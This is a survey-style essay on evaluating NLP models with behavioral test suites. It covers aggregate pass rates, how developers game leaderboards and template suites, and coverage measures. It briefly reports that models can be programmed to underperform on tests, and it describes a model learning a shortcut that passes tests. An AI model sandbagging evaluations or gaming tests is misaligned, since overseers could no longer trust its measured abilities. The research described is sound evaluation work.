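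Luz de Araujo and Roth also used G in their work on instructions, where they added a written rule to the prompt for each functionality, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer," instead of training models on test cases. To calculate G-func, they removed the rule that applied to the case being tested, and for G-class they removed every rule from the same capability. The models ranged from an 80-million-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 to ChatGPT.

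On average, the rules lowered the combined scores of models with fewer than a billion parameters and raised those of models with 3 billion or more. For the smaller models, the two halves of G were more useful than the combined score. The rules improved the suite results of models with as few as 250 million parameters, but only models with at least 3 billion also improved on ordinary data. For models between those sizes, the combined score fell even though the rules worked on the suite as Luz de Araujo and Roth intended.

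### Overall pass rates in recent suites

Several suites from 2025 and 2026 have both an overall pass rate and a breakdown. Hämmerl and colleagues built one of them, LocCheck, which they describe as a kind of CheckList for translation metrics. It covers details that matter to professional translators, such as long numbers, text in capitals and the non-breaking space that French uses before some punctuation marks. They report overall accuracy in the main text and discuss individual categories in an appendix.

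The overall score and the category results were useful in different ways. Changing how COMETKiwi splits text into pieces raised overall accuracy from 45.1% to 49.5% on the internal version of the suite and from 30.1% to 35.8% on the public one, so the change helped, although the results were still poor. The category results showed why the change was needed. The original metric could not distinguish a non-breaking space from an ordinary one, so it could learn the French rule properly only after the change.

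An overall rate is harder to interpret when models take different tests. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether AI companies' models follow the companies' own published guidelines. On its main measure, Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Each company's models answered prompts based on that company's guidelines, and a model from the same company judged the answers. The 18-point gap between Anthropic and Google could come from better models, easier guidelines or a more lenient judge. A second comparison in the paper reduces the effect of differences in judges' leniency by averaging verdicts from all three companies' judges.

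OpenAI's own suite tests every model against the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that test 225 specific points in it. GPT-5 Thinking judges every model, grading each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response passes if its median grade is 6 or 7. Overall pass rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe also report pass rates for each main section of the Model Spec.

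One statistical reason to combine results is that each point may be tested with very few prompts. This suite has 596 prompts for 225 points, an average of fewer than three per point. A model tested on three prompts can only score 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so one unlucky response changes the rate by 33 percentage points. Pooling the prompts gives a much steadier rate but loses detail. Guo and Wolfe accept that loss and call the result a "low-resolution view". They chose to cover the whole document thinly because OpenAI has other tests that examine particular risks more closely.

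They also warn readers not to put much faith in the overall percentages, since a trivial prompt counts as much as an important one and a rare situation as much as a common one. They consider section-by-section comparisons of models more informative. Here the sections and the total mostly agree. GPT-5 Thinking had the highest rate and GPT-4o the lowest in almost every section, usually at least 10 points apart, so most reasonable weightings would put GPT-5 Thinking ahead of GPT-4o. GPT-5 Thinking's lead may be slightly inflated, since it graded its own responses.

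The overall rates are much less useful for telling the best models apart. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, 2 points below GPT-5 Thinking. If the prompts are independent and the two models' results are unrelated, the standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so chance alone could easily produce the gap.

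## The view that a scored suite becomes another benchmark to game

A developer whose model trails a rival by 2 points can build a better model, or train the existing one on sentences like those in the suite. The second option takes much less work. If it raises the score without a matching improvement in the skills the score is meant to measure, the developer has gamed the score.

Critics of aggregate scores expect developers to game them. A single score ranks models immediately, while a table of 29 pass rates ranks them only after someone decides how much each rate matters. A high rank brings customers and publicity, so developers have a reason to work on whatever raises the score. Behavioral suites are especially easy to game because software generates many of their test cases from a limited set of templates, which a model can learn. The argument is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds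 that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies of problems with AI benchmarks and lists gaming among the systemic flaws. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark. This suggests how much a good score is worth, though spending money on computing isn't gaming. Scores can also have legal consequences, since the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A developer who wants to avoid extra obligations might prefer a low score, and the review discusses models that developers can program to underperform on tests.

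### A diagnostic set outside the ranking

One way to avoid the problem is to publish a diagnostic suite but leave it out of the ranking. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) did this. Its leaderboard ranked models by the macro-average of their scores on nine language tasks. The website also reported results on a separate diagnostic set of 1,100 labeled examples, which covered 33 linguistic phenomena such as double negation. One of its sentence pairs is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird." The second sentence implies the first, but not vice versa.

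Wang and colleagues offered this set "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool." They picked the examples by hand to illustrate particular phenomena, so they didn't expect the results to reflect how well a model would perform in real applications. They recommended comparing different models on the same category and advised against comparing one model's results across categories.

The distinction affected which model looked best. Among the models that Wang and colleagues trained, the one with the highest GLUE average (70.0) was trained on all the tasks together. It scored 22 on the diagnostic set, where 100 is perfect and 0 is roughly chance. A model of the same design, trained on each task separately, averaged 66.5 on GLUE but scored 28 on the diagnostic set. If the leaderboard had used the diagnostic score, developers would have had a reason to prefer training on each task separately.

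Later users don't have to follow such advice, however. Tan and Monz, for example, used the ACES-Score to announce a new state of the art, even though the score's creators had advised against strong claims based on it alone.

### How companies have treated a ranking

The best evidence that companies try to raise their models' places in a ranking comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site estimates each model's strength from the votes and ranks the models by that estimate. Chatbot Arena gives every model a single number, although it isn't a behavioral suite and has no templates.

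Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed about 2 million of these contests. They found that the site let some companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, as it prepared to release Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

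Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Every score contains some random error, and that error probably raised the highest one. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can explain the gap. A developer who can hide the lower score still benefits from it. When the team submitted two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

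If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points. If 27 equally good versions were scored independently, the highest score would be roughly 20 points too high on average.

Pass rates have the same weakness. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model that would each pass 80% of all possible cases, and tests each on 500 cases. The standard error of each pass rate is 1.8 points, so the highest-scoring version would pass about 83.6% on average. In practice this chance gain would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to fail the same cases.

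Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on Chatbot Arena data by raising its share of a fixed amount of training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. This result fits the definition of gaming fairly well, although a model that gives better answers to Arena users has also learned something useful.

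The study has two important limits. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, a conflict the paper acknowledges. The researchers also couldn't see the scores of other companies' private versions, so they couldn't calculate how much Meta or Google had gained. But they documented that companies tested many versions and didn't have to disclose all the results.

### Training on half of HateCheck

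Chatbot Arena's prompts come from a large and varied group of people. A template-based suite has much less variety, so a model can learn it from far fewer examples. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, trained BERT on half of HateCheck (fewer than 1,900 sentences) and tested it on other HateCheck cases. For comparison, they trained other models on tweets alone or on tweets followed by HateCheck, using one dataset of about 25,000 tweets and another of about 100,000.

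Every model that had trained on HateCheck did far better on the suite than the models that had trained only on tweets. Training on tens of thousands of tweets first made no significant difference to the HateCheck results. But the model that had trained on HateCheck and no tweets did much worse at classifying tweets than the models that had trained on them. A developer could therefore get an excellent HateCheck score with a poor hate speech detector.

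The researchers then repeated the training while leaving out one functionality, one targeted group or one capability at a time. Accuracy on the omitted functionalities and groups improved significantly. The improvement for groups is less surprising, because HateCheck uses the same templates for all seven groups and changes only the name. Accuracy on the omitted capabilities fell slightly, but the change was small enough to be chance. Training on one kind of negated sentence seemed to help with another kind, but training on everything except negation didn't help with negation.

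Training on HateCheck also made models that had already learned from tweets worse at classifying tweets. One harmless tweet contained a request for a scholarship written with spaces between the letters. After the training, the model's probability for the correct label fell from 98.46% to 1.39%. HateCheck includes hateful posts with spaces between letters but no harmless ones, and Luz de Araujo and Roth suspect that the model had learned to treat the spacing as a sign of hate.

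Some predictions improved. The probability that the model gave to the correct label for a hateful tweet about men rose from 21.35% to 98.42%, even though men are not one of HateCheck's seven groups. Both examples are among the tweets whose predictions changed most, so they aren't typical. The significant fall in overall performance is better evidence that the changes did more harm than good.

### What training on a suite teaches

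In their later BELUGA experiments, Luz de Araujo and Roth extended this approach to three tasks: classifying the sentiment of movie reviews, detecting duplicate questions and answering questions about a passage. They compared four ways of training BERT models:

- ordinary data only
- ordinary data, then suite cases
- ordinary data and suite cases mixed together
- ordinary data, then the mixture

They combined each of the last three with eight training methods, seven of which might help a model cope with unfamiliar cases. This gave 24 variants for each task. The table shows results for standard training with ordinary data followed by the mixture. Each number is a value of G, the score that combines a suite average with performance on ordinary data.

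| Task | No suite training | Seen functionalities | Unseen functionalities | Unseen capabilities | Unseen test types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 93.92 | 90.04 | 80.35 | 71.93 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.70 | 94.25 | 79.16 | 75.89 | 75.27 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 89.82 | 68.17 | 63.54 | 62.94 |

All 72 variants scored highest on functionalities they had trained on. On all three tasks, average scores were lower on unseen functionalities, lower still on unseen capabilities, and lowest on unseen test types. Even the seen functionalities were tested with cases not used in training, so the models had learned patterns that the new cases shared with the old ones.

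Reading comprehension is the clearest example of a misleading gain. Rearranging the formula for G gives an average pass rate of about 56% before training on the suite and 97% afterward. When the researchers left the tested capability out of training, the average was only about 51%. A developer who reported the 97% would seem to have nearly solved the task, even though the model was no better than before on capabilities left out of its training.

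The sentiment results show that training on a suite can also help with behaviors outside it, which suggests that not every gain from suite training is gaming. On unseen functionalities, 22 of the 24 variants scored significantly higher than the model with no suite training, by up to 18.44 points. On unseen capabilities, 20 variants improved, by up to 12.84 points.

Part of the gain may have come from learning the suite's format. The movie reviews have only positive and negative labels, whereas the suite also has neutral cases and many sentences about airlines. Training on any part of the suite could teach a model when to answer "neutral," which would help on other parts. The experiments don't show how much of the 18.44 points came from learning the format and how much from a better grasp of sentiment.

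The gains were also much smaller on the other tasks. For duplicate questions, the best improvements were 6.91 points on unseen functionalities and 2.19 on unseen capabilities. For reading comprehension, they were 4.70 and 0.51, and none of the improvements on unseen capabilities was statistically significant. Luz de Araujo and Roth don't recommend training on behavioral tests with current methods, though they think better methods might make it worthwhile.

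### A model that gave one answer to reviews and another to tests

One of Luz de Araujo and Roth's sentiment models, trained on ordinary reviews and then on only the invariance and directional tests, learned an odd way to pass. It labeled 95.18% of ordinary reviews negative, although only 47.25% of them were. On minimum functionality cases, it labeled just 0.29% negative, although 43.42% were.

Invariance tests can produce this behavior because a model that never changes its answer passes them all. The minimum functionality tests would have penalized it, but the researchers had left them out of this model's training. The model ended up predicting "negative" for text that resembled movie reviews and "positive" for text that resembled the suite.

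This experiment was deliberately artificial, and a developer would normally also train on the minimum functionality tests. In the corresponding experiment on duplicate questions, the model didn't collapse this way. It labeled 58.70% of ordinary pairs as different questions, close to the correct 63.25%. The directional tests for that task have known answers, so a constant answer would have failed many of them.

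Models can pass some tests easily without gaming them. Certain directional tests for sentiment require that a change to a sentence not make the model more confident. The models' average confidence was already 0.97, so it had little room to rise. Passing such a test counts as much in an average as passing a difficult one.

### Overlap without a leaderboard

Developers can also train on data similar to a suite's test cases without trying to raise a score. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built a hate speech detector over four rounds. In each round, people wrote posts intended to fool the current model, and the team used these posts to train the next one. The first model got 60% of HateCheck cases right and the last got 95%, compared with 77% for the best model in the original HateCheck study.

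Vidgen and colleagues warned that HateCheck might not be "truly independent" of their training data. In the second round, they had given the writers a list of weaknesses in hate speech detectors, drawn from earlier research. HateCheck tests for similar weaknesses, and two members of the team, Vidgen and Waseem, had also worked on it. The team found no exact copies of HateCheck's test cases in the training data, but found 21 matches, or 0.05% of the data, after removing punctuation and differences in capitalization. The larger risk is that many other sentences followed the same patterns with different words, which a search for matches wouldn't find.

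Other evidence also showed that the detector had improved. The writers fooled the first model with 54.7% of their posts and the last with 27.7%, even though they had become better at it. Still, the last model, which got 95% of HateCheck right, was wrong on more than a quarter of the posts by people who were trying to fool it. That shows how much difficulty remained outside the suite, though 27.7% isn't an estimate of how often the model would fail in use, because these posts were harder than ordinary ones.

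Sentences that differ by only a few words are easy for testers to write and also easy for a model to learn. In the project's second round, writers sometimes reused a sentence pattern and changed only the group's name. When there were many examples of one pattern, the model could easily classify them all, so the team banned templates from later rounds.

### How many tasks a developer would have to train on

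How hard it is to game a score depends partly on how the score is calculated. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining results by treating a leaderboard as an election. The tasks are the voters, the models are the candidates, and training a model on a task counts as bribing a voter. For each model, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train it on for it to rank first.

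On a hypothetical leaderboard with 24 tasks, a middling model scores 50% on every task and the leader scores 75%. To match the leader's arithmetic mean, the middling model needs 24 × 25 = 600 more percentage points in total. If training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100%, a gain of 50 points, then training on 12 tasks is enough.

Mean win rate works differently. On each task, it takes the share of models that a given model matches or beats, and it then averages these shares. Suppose the middling model's win rate is 50% on every task and the leader's is 95%. Training on a task raises the win rate there to 100%. If the developer trains on k tasks, the model catches up when

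0.50 + 0.50 × k/24 ≥ 0.95

This gives k ≥ 21.6, so the developer has to train on 22 of the 24 tasks. Because a perfect score on a task counts no more than a narrow win, large gains on a few tasks can't make up for ordinary results on the rest.

Gordienko and colleagues applied the method to results for 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. They also tried two other rules, one that ranks models by their median task score and one that requires the winner to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. The table shows the median number of tasks a developer would need, across all models.

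| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These medians describe a typical model, which on a leaderboard with thousands of entries is far from the top. Companies with models near the top have more to gain from gaming and need a smaller increase in score. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.98% of models could reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on five tasks or fewer. Under mean win rate the share was 0.49%, which is still about 22 models, so changing the rule makes gaming harder but doesn't prevent it.

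The analysis measures how vulnerable the rankings are to gaming, not whether anyone has gamed them. It assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score there and has no effect on other tasks, and that competing models don't change. These assumptions favor the developer, because in practice training on leaked questions may raise a score only part of the way and may damage other abilities, as the HateCheck experiments showed.

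Finding the optimal set of tasks is also NP-hard under mean win rate, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection in practice, because Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for both collections with standard software.

Mean win rate has its own serious drawback because a model's score depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Adding a weak competitor can raise some models' scores more than others'. Partly for this reason, HELM, a large evaluation project that began with mean win rate, used an ordinary mean for a new leaderboard in 2025.

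The macro-average of a behavioral suite is also an arithmetic mean, taken over functionalities instead of tasks. The BERT-based detector discussed earlier passed only 12.8% of HateCheck's harmless sentences that negate something hateful. If its developer trained it to pass them all and nothing else changed, the macro-average over 29 functionalities would rise by 87.2/29, or about 3 points. HateCheck has only 133 such cases, and anyone could write more for training.

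### Hidden, refreshed and held-out tests

The usual defense against gaming is to keep the test answers secret. For some GLUE tasks, Wang and colleagues used test labels that had never been published, and the website limited users to two submissions a day so that they couldn't gradually tune a model to the hidden answers. The limit also makes it harder to try many versions and report the one that scored highest by chance.

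Keeping the answers secret stops a model from memorizing them, but the model can still learn the template. In both sets of experiments by Luz de Araujo and Roth, the models did well on unseen cases because they had trained on similar ones. If a suite's owner publishes half the sentences from each template and hides the rest, the hidden half gives little protection against gaming.

Hiding whole capabilities would work better. A tester could publish the tests for some capabilities, keep the rest secret, and compare a model's pass rates on the two parts. The reading comprehension model would look suspicious, with averages of about 97% on the published part and 51% on the hidden part. But the hidden part might be harder, so the tester would also need results from a model that had never trained on the suite. Here, the untrained model's average of about 56% provides that comparison.

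Hiding a single functionality can also expose a shortcut. The suite for duplicate questions pairs "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" with "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", which means the same thing, and "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" with "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?", which doesn't. Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that a model trained on only one of these patterns may give the same answer on the other and get every case of it wrong. A hidden functionality is less useful when it resembles a published one and has the same answer, because the shortcut then works on both.

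Keeping tests secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Luz de Araujo and Roth were able to correct the CheckList cases about whether Rachel is faithful to Christian because the suite was public. If those cases had been secret, a model that answered them correctly would have kept losing points.

Testers can also keep replacing the cases. Vidgen and colleagues collected about 10,000 new posts per round, which took 20 annotators four months in total. But new cases may resemble the old ones if the same people write them. In the second round, the team's models did well when every annotator's posts appeared in both the training and test data. When the team kept some annotators' posts out of training, the models did substantially worse on the test data. After that, the team took about half of each test set from annotators whose posts weren't in the training data.

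Chatbot Arena is an extreme case of constant replacement, since visitors can write new prompts every day. Companies still tested many private versions of their models, and training on old prompts still helped models with similar new ones. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. These rules would reduce selective reporting, but they wouldn't stop a company from training on the prompts it had collected.

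### What the score adds to the problem

A defender of aggregate scores can fairly reply that developers can train on a suite whether or not anyone combines its results. In the HateCheck experiments, access to the published test cases was enough to train on them, without any ranking. The overlap that Vidgen and colleagues reported seems to have arisen because both their project and HateCheck drew on earlier research into what detectors get wrong. Withholding the average would not have prevented the training or the overlap.

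Separate pass rates can also become targets. A company could train its model on all 29 HateCheck functionalities and advertise that the model passes every one. A customer might find that claim more convincing than an average of 95%, though it would be no better as evidence.

The score does add a common goal, since it gives every developer the same reason to pick the version with the highest number. Without it, a developer who has tested 27 versions has to decide which pass rates matter before choosing the best one, and rivals may decide differently. If the score is an arithmetic mean, developers can raise it most easily by improving the functionalities with the lowest pass rates, whether or not those matter to users. That can be useful, since the lowest pass rates often reflect real faults, but training on the published templates may raise a rate without fixing the fault behind it.

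A well-designed score can also discourage some kinds of gaming. The model that answered only 3.82% of ordinary questions correctly received a very low score under BELUGA's harmonic mean. This protection is limited, because the reading comprehension model in the table above kept an exact match of 83.41% on ordinary questions without improving on unseen capabilities.

Separate studies support different parts of the critics' view. Chatbot Arena shows that companies test many versions when a ranking matters to them, and the training experiments show that a model can easily learn a template suite. None of these studies documents a developer training on a behavioral suite to win a ranking. The training experiments also used BERT models, which are far smaller than current ones, so today's models might carry over either more or less of what they learn from a suite.

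An average also makes gaming harder to notice. If the BERT-based detector's developer trained it on negated hate, the macro-average would rise by 3 points, which could have many causes. The full table would show one pass rate jumping from 12.8% to 100% while the other 28 stayed the same. A reader who saw that could test the model on negated sentences that didn't come from HateCheck's templates.

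## Whether a suite tests the capabilities that matter

Even a full table of pass rates leaves out behaviors that nobody tested. A suite's coverage measures how much is missing. It is the share of important behaviors that the suite tests at all, whether or not the model passes.

Coverage and pass rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten behaviors matter for an airline's chatbot, and a suite tests four of them. The model passes every case for three behaviors and fails every case for the fourth, so coverage is 40% and the macro-average pass rate is 75%. If the developer deletes the cases for the fourth behavior, coverage drops to 30% and the pass rate rises to 100%. Neither pass rate depends on how well the model handles the six untested behaviors.

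### Coverage of written instructions

Coverage is easiest to calculate when someone has already written down what a system should do. *Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, 2026) calculates it for agent skills, which are shared written instructions for AI agents on tasks such as editing spreadsheets and reading PDF files. One skill requires the agent to calculate spreadsheet values with Excel formulas rather than paste in results calculated elsewhere.

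Tan and colleagues split each instruction into a condition and an expected behavior. For example, the condition might be that the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, and the expected behavior that it uses formulas. The agent passes if it uses formulas and fails if it does the calculation in Python, and the instruction counts as covered in both cases. If the agent never adds a calculated value, the instruction is not covered and there is no verdict.

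They applied this to SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 tasks that come with 202 skill documents. A language model proposed instructions to check and people corrected its list, which left 4,283. A second language model then judged the agents' runs. The table shows averages over three runs of every task:

| Model (and agent software) | Instructions covered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (OpenHands) | 45.51% | 40.23% |
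| DeepSeek V4 Flash (OpenHands) | 43.73% | 32.95% |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 43.60% | 53.26% |
| GLM 5.1 (OpenHands) | 41.64% | 37.55% |
| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 38.66% | 52.87% |

The benchmark left more than half of the instructions untested for every agent. Task success was also a poor guide to coverage, since the agent that completed the fewest tasks had the second-highest coverage. In 88.58% of 359 sampled cases, the judge agreed with people on whether a run covered an instruction, so its mistakes could shift these figures by several points but could not hide near-full coverage.

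With a template suite, the tester chooses the inputs, so coverage is the same for every model. With agents, what a task tests depends partly on how the agent does it. For example, an agent may finish a PDF task by extracting the text and never use the rest of the skill. The percentages describe single runs, so several runs together could cover more.

Separating untested instructions from failed ones is useful because they need different remedies. An untested instruction needs a new task. For failed instructions, the researchers rewrote the skill to emphasize what the agent had ignored, and on average 16.0% of the failed tasks then succeeded. Some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without the rewrite.

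### Uneven numbers of test items

Suites can also cover a behavior very thinly. AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) surveyed diagnostic datasets, which test whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. The oldest that they count is FraCaS, a set of 346 problems from 1996:

| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers ("all", "most") | 80 |
| Time | 75 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 55 |
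| Plurals | 33 |
| Comparatives | 31 |
| Anaphora (words such as "she" that refer back) | 28 |
| Adjectives | 23 |
| Attitudes (such as belief) | 13 |
| Verbs | 8 |

A model that got all 80 quantifier problems right could still fail up to 3.7% of such problems, by the 95% bound explained earlier. For the eight verb problems, the bound is 31%. In a micro-average, quantifiers would count for 23% of the score and verbs for 2%.

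More items in the existing categories would fix the problem with verbs, but FraCaS would still have no category for world knowledge or common sense. The diagnostic set published with GLUE puts 284 of its roughly 1,100 examples in that category, so a model with a perfect FraCaS score might still do badly on about a quarter of that set.

Counting categories doesn't reveal such gaps. FraCaS has nine main categories and GLUE only four, partly because adjectives are a main category in FraCaS and a subcategory in GLUE. AL Jallad and colleagues found no standard set of phenomena that a diagnostic dataset should cover and no common way to name them. They suggest that linguists help build a shared hierarchy.

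CheckList's published tests also cover capabilities unevenly. The sentiment analysis table has 17 tests, including five for vocabulary, four for negation and one for the order of events. It has none for taxonomy, coreference or logic, although all three are on CheckList's suggested list of capabilities.

Ribeiro and colleagues also state that they chose tests with high failure rates for this table. That suits a paper about finding faults, but an average over the table would probably exaggerate how often the models fail on the full suite. It could also favor whichever model happened to do well on the selected tests.

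### One test that reverses a ranking

The four negation tests in that table show how much the selection can matter. These are failure rates for the three commercial services and the BERT model trained on movie reviews:

| Test | Microsoft | BERT | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8% | 13.2% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| Negated neutral ("This aircraft is not private.") | 40.4% | 98.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% |
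| Negation at the end ("I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't.") | 100.0% | 84.8% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Negated positive with an unrelated remark in the middle | 98.4% | 74.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| **Mean of all four** | 64.4% | 67.6% | 71.1% | 75.9% |
| **Mean without "negated neutral"** | 72.4% | 57.3% | 81.5% | 76.5% |

Microsoft's service has a slightly lower mean failure rate than BERT across the four tests. If the "negated neutral" test is left out, BERT's mean is 15 points lower.

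BERT did so badly on that test mainly because its training data had no neutral label. Whether the test belongs in the average depends on what the average is for. An airline that wants to set aside neutral messages needs a model that can recognize them, and this version of BERT can't. Someone who wants to know how well BERT understands negation should leave the test out, or first train the model with a neutral label.

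The missing label doesn't explain every reversal in the table. Google's and Amazon's services can both answer "neutral," but Google's is about 5 points better than Amazon's with the test included and about 5 points worse without it.

Both versions of the suite cover negation, so a report that listed only the capabilities tested would describe them identically. Testers therefore have to describe coverage in terms of narrower behaviors, and they should decide which of those matter before they see the results. Otherwise they can find a reason to drop any test on which their preferred model does badly.

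### How much a list of behaviors helps

Testers can reduce such gaps by working from a written list. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the effect in a study of 18 people with NLP experience, who each had two hours, including instructions, to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. One third received no guidance, another third received short descriptions of CheckList's capabilities, and the rest also received its tools for templates and word lists. These are the averages per person:

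| | No guidance | Capability list | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Tests that found a bug rated 3 or higher | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Nearly all the improvement in breadth came from the list. The templates mostly added cases, which made each test more thorough. Participants without guidance tested only robustness, vocabulary, taxonomy and, in a few instances, semantic roles.

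The participants rated the bugs they found on this scale:

1. The behavior is acceptable
2. A small bug
3. A bug that deserves a closer look and a fix
4. A serious bug that might make the model unfit for release
5. A bug that should keep any model out of production

The ratings were personal judgments, but when someone who had written none of the tests rated the same bugs, the overall results were nearly identical. Severity ratings help a team decide which behaviors matter, but they apply only to bugs that someone has found, so they can't show how serious the faults in an untested capability would be. To avoid this, a team could ask, before writing any tests, how bad a failure of each behavior would be.

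The study counted capabilities from the same list that it had given to two of the groups, so it shows that people cover more of a list when they can see it, not that the list contains everything important. A separate session with the Microsoft team behind the commercial sentiment service suggests that the list leaves some important things out. In about five hours, the team came up with roughly 30 tests. Some checked behaviors that the researchers hadn't thought of, such as handling hashtags ("#IHateYou") and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). The team also proposed new capabilities, including handling texts of different lengths and recognizing sentiment that depends on what people expect, as when a passenger writes that there was no air conditioning.

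The percentage of listed capabilities that a suite tests is meaningful only if readers can see the list, because a tester can raise the percentage by deleting capabilities that have no tests.

### Coverage of expected use

Counting how many behaviors on a list a suite tests gives common and rare behaviors the same weight. A developer with access to real inputs can instead estimate what share of them involve a tested behavior. For example, if an airline's customers send five kinds of message that make up 50%, 30%, 15%, 4% and 1% of the total, a suite that tests only the two most common kinds covers 40% of the list but 80% of the messages.

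The developer could estimate that 80% by drawing 300 messages at random and sorting them by hand. If 240 involve a tested behavior, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 points. If all 300 do, the suite could still miss up to 1% of messages, by the rule of three.

That last 1% might matter most. If it consisted of passengers reporting medical emergencies, a suite without a test for them would have a serious gap, however good its coverage looked. Test writers therefore have to consider severity separately from frequency. They can use a random sample to find common cases, but they need experts to add the rare, dangerous ones.

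The categories also have to be narrow. BERT, for example, handled most negations in movie reviews but failed on many of the simple test sentences. A developer who sorted inputs only by whether they contained a negation would count the "not poor" test as covering every negation, including the much harder sentences with a remark between the "not" and the word it applies to.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes measuring coverage for AI agents along several dimensions, including the tools an agent has used and the sequences of decisions it has made. Developers can calculate this coverage from recordings of past runs without paying for new ones. But recordings from an existing product only show how people have used it so far. Customers may have stopped asking for things the agent does badly, and a new product has no recordings.

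### Whether code coverage predicts fault detection

Programmers have a much more exact measure, code coverage, which in its simplest form is the share of a program's statements that run during testing. They have spent years studying whether tests with higher coverage find more faults.

Inozemtseva and Holmes generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java systems and measured how many deliberately planted faults each suite caught (*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, 2014). Suites with higher coverage caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was weaker, ranging from low to moderate. The paper concludes that it is "not generally safe to assume that effectiveness is correlated with coverage" (quoted in It Will Never Work in Theory's 2021 article of the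 same title).

Later evidence is mixed, as *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) notes. Planted faults may also differ from real ones. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) counted the real bugs detected by tests that language models wrote. The correlation between statement coverage and bug detection was 0.37 or 0.47, depending on how the researchers combined the results. Squaring those numbers suggests that coverage accounted for about 14% or 22% of the variation in bug detection.

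*On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) describes two more studies. In the first, Kochhar and colleagues studied 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of bugs reported after release. Popular projects may have both more tests and more people reporting bugs, which could hide a benefit of coverage. In the second, Chekam and colleagues found that tests detected significantly more failures only once coverage was high.

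Code coverage is an imperfect comparison for behavioral testing. A program statement counts as covered when it runs, even if no test checks the result, whereas a covered behavior in a suite like HateCheck has an expected answer. But nobody can count a language model's behaviors the way they can count a program's statements.

Suite size is a problem here too. In the CheckList study, people who had the list wrote more tests, so they might have found more bugs even without testing a wider range of capabilities. The averages suggest that breadth also helped. About 38% of the tests written without guidance found a bug worth fixing, compared with 54% of the tests written by people who had only the list. This evidence is weak because each group had six people.

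Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) propose examining the link between testing goals and faults more directly, by estimating how well a set of goals represents a given fault and how likely tests that meet those goals are to detect it. In behavioral testing, the corresponding check would be to collect faults users reported and count how many the suite would have caught.

### Activity inside the network

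Some researchers have tried to find an equivalent of code coverage inside neural networks by measuring how much of a network's range of activity a suite triggers. This abandons the black-box principle because it requires the model's internal values, which companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide.

In *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*, Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) divided each neuron's range of possible values into intervals and defined coverage as the share of all these intervals that the test inputs reach. They counted only words and pairs of words that matter for the model's predictions, to keep the calculation manageable and ignore irrelevant activity.

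They used the measure to shrink CheckList suites. Starting with up to 1,500 cases for each kind of test, they added cases one by one and discarded any that didn't increase coverage enough. They might drop "We like this food", for example, if "I liked the cabin crew" had already triggered the same activity. The resulting suites were 64% smaller on average, and the researchers report that failure detection improved by 13%.

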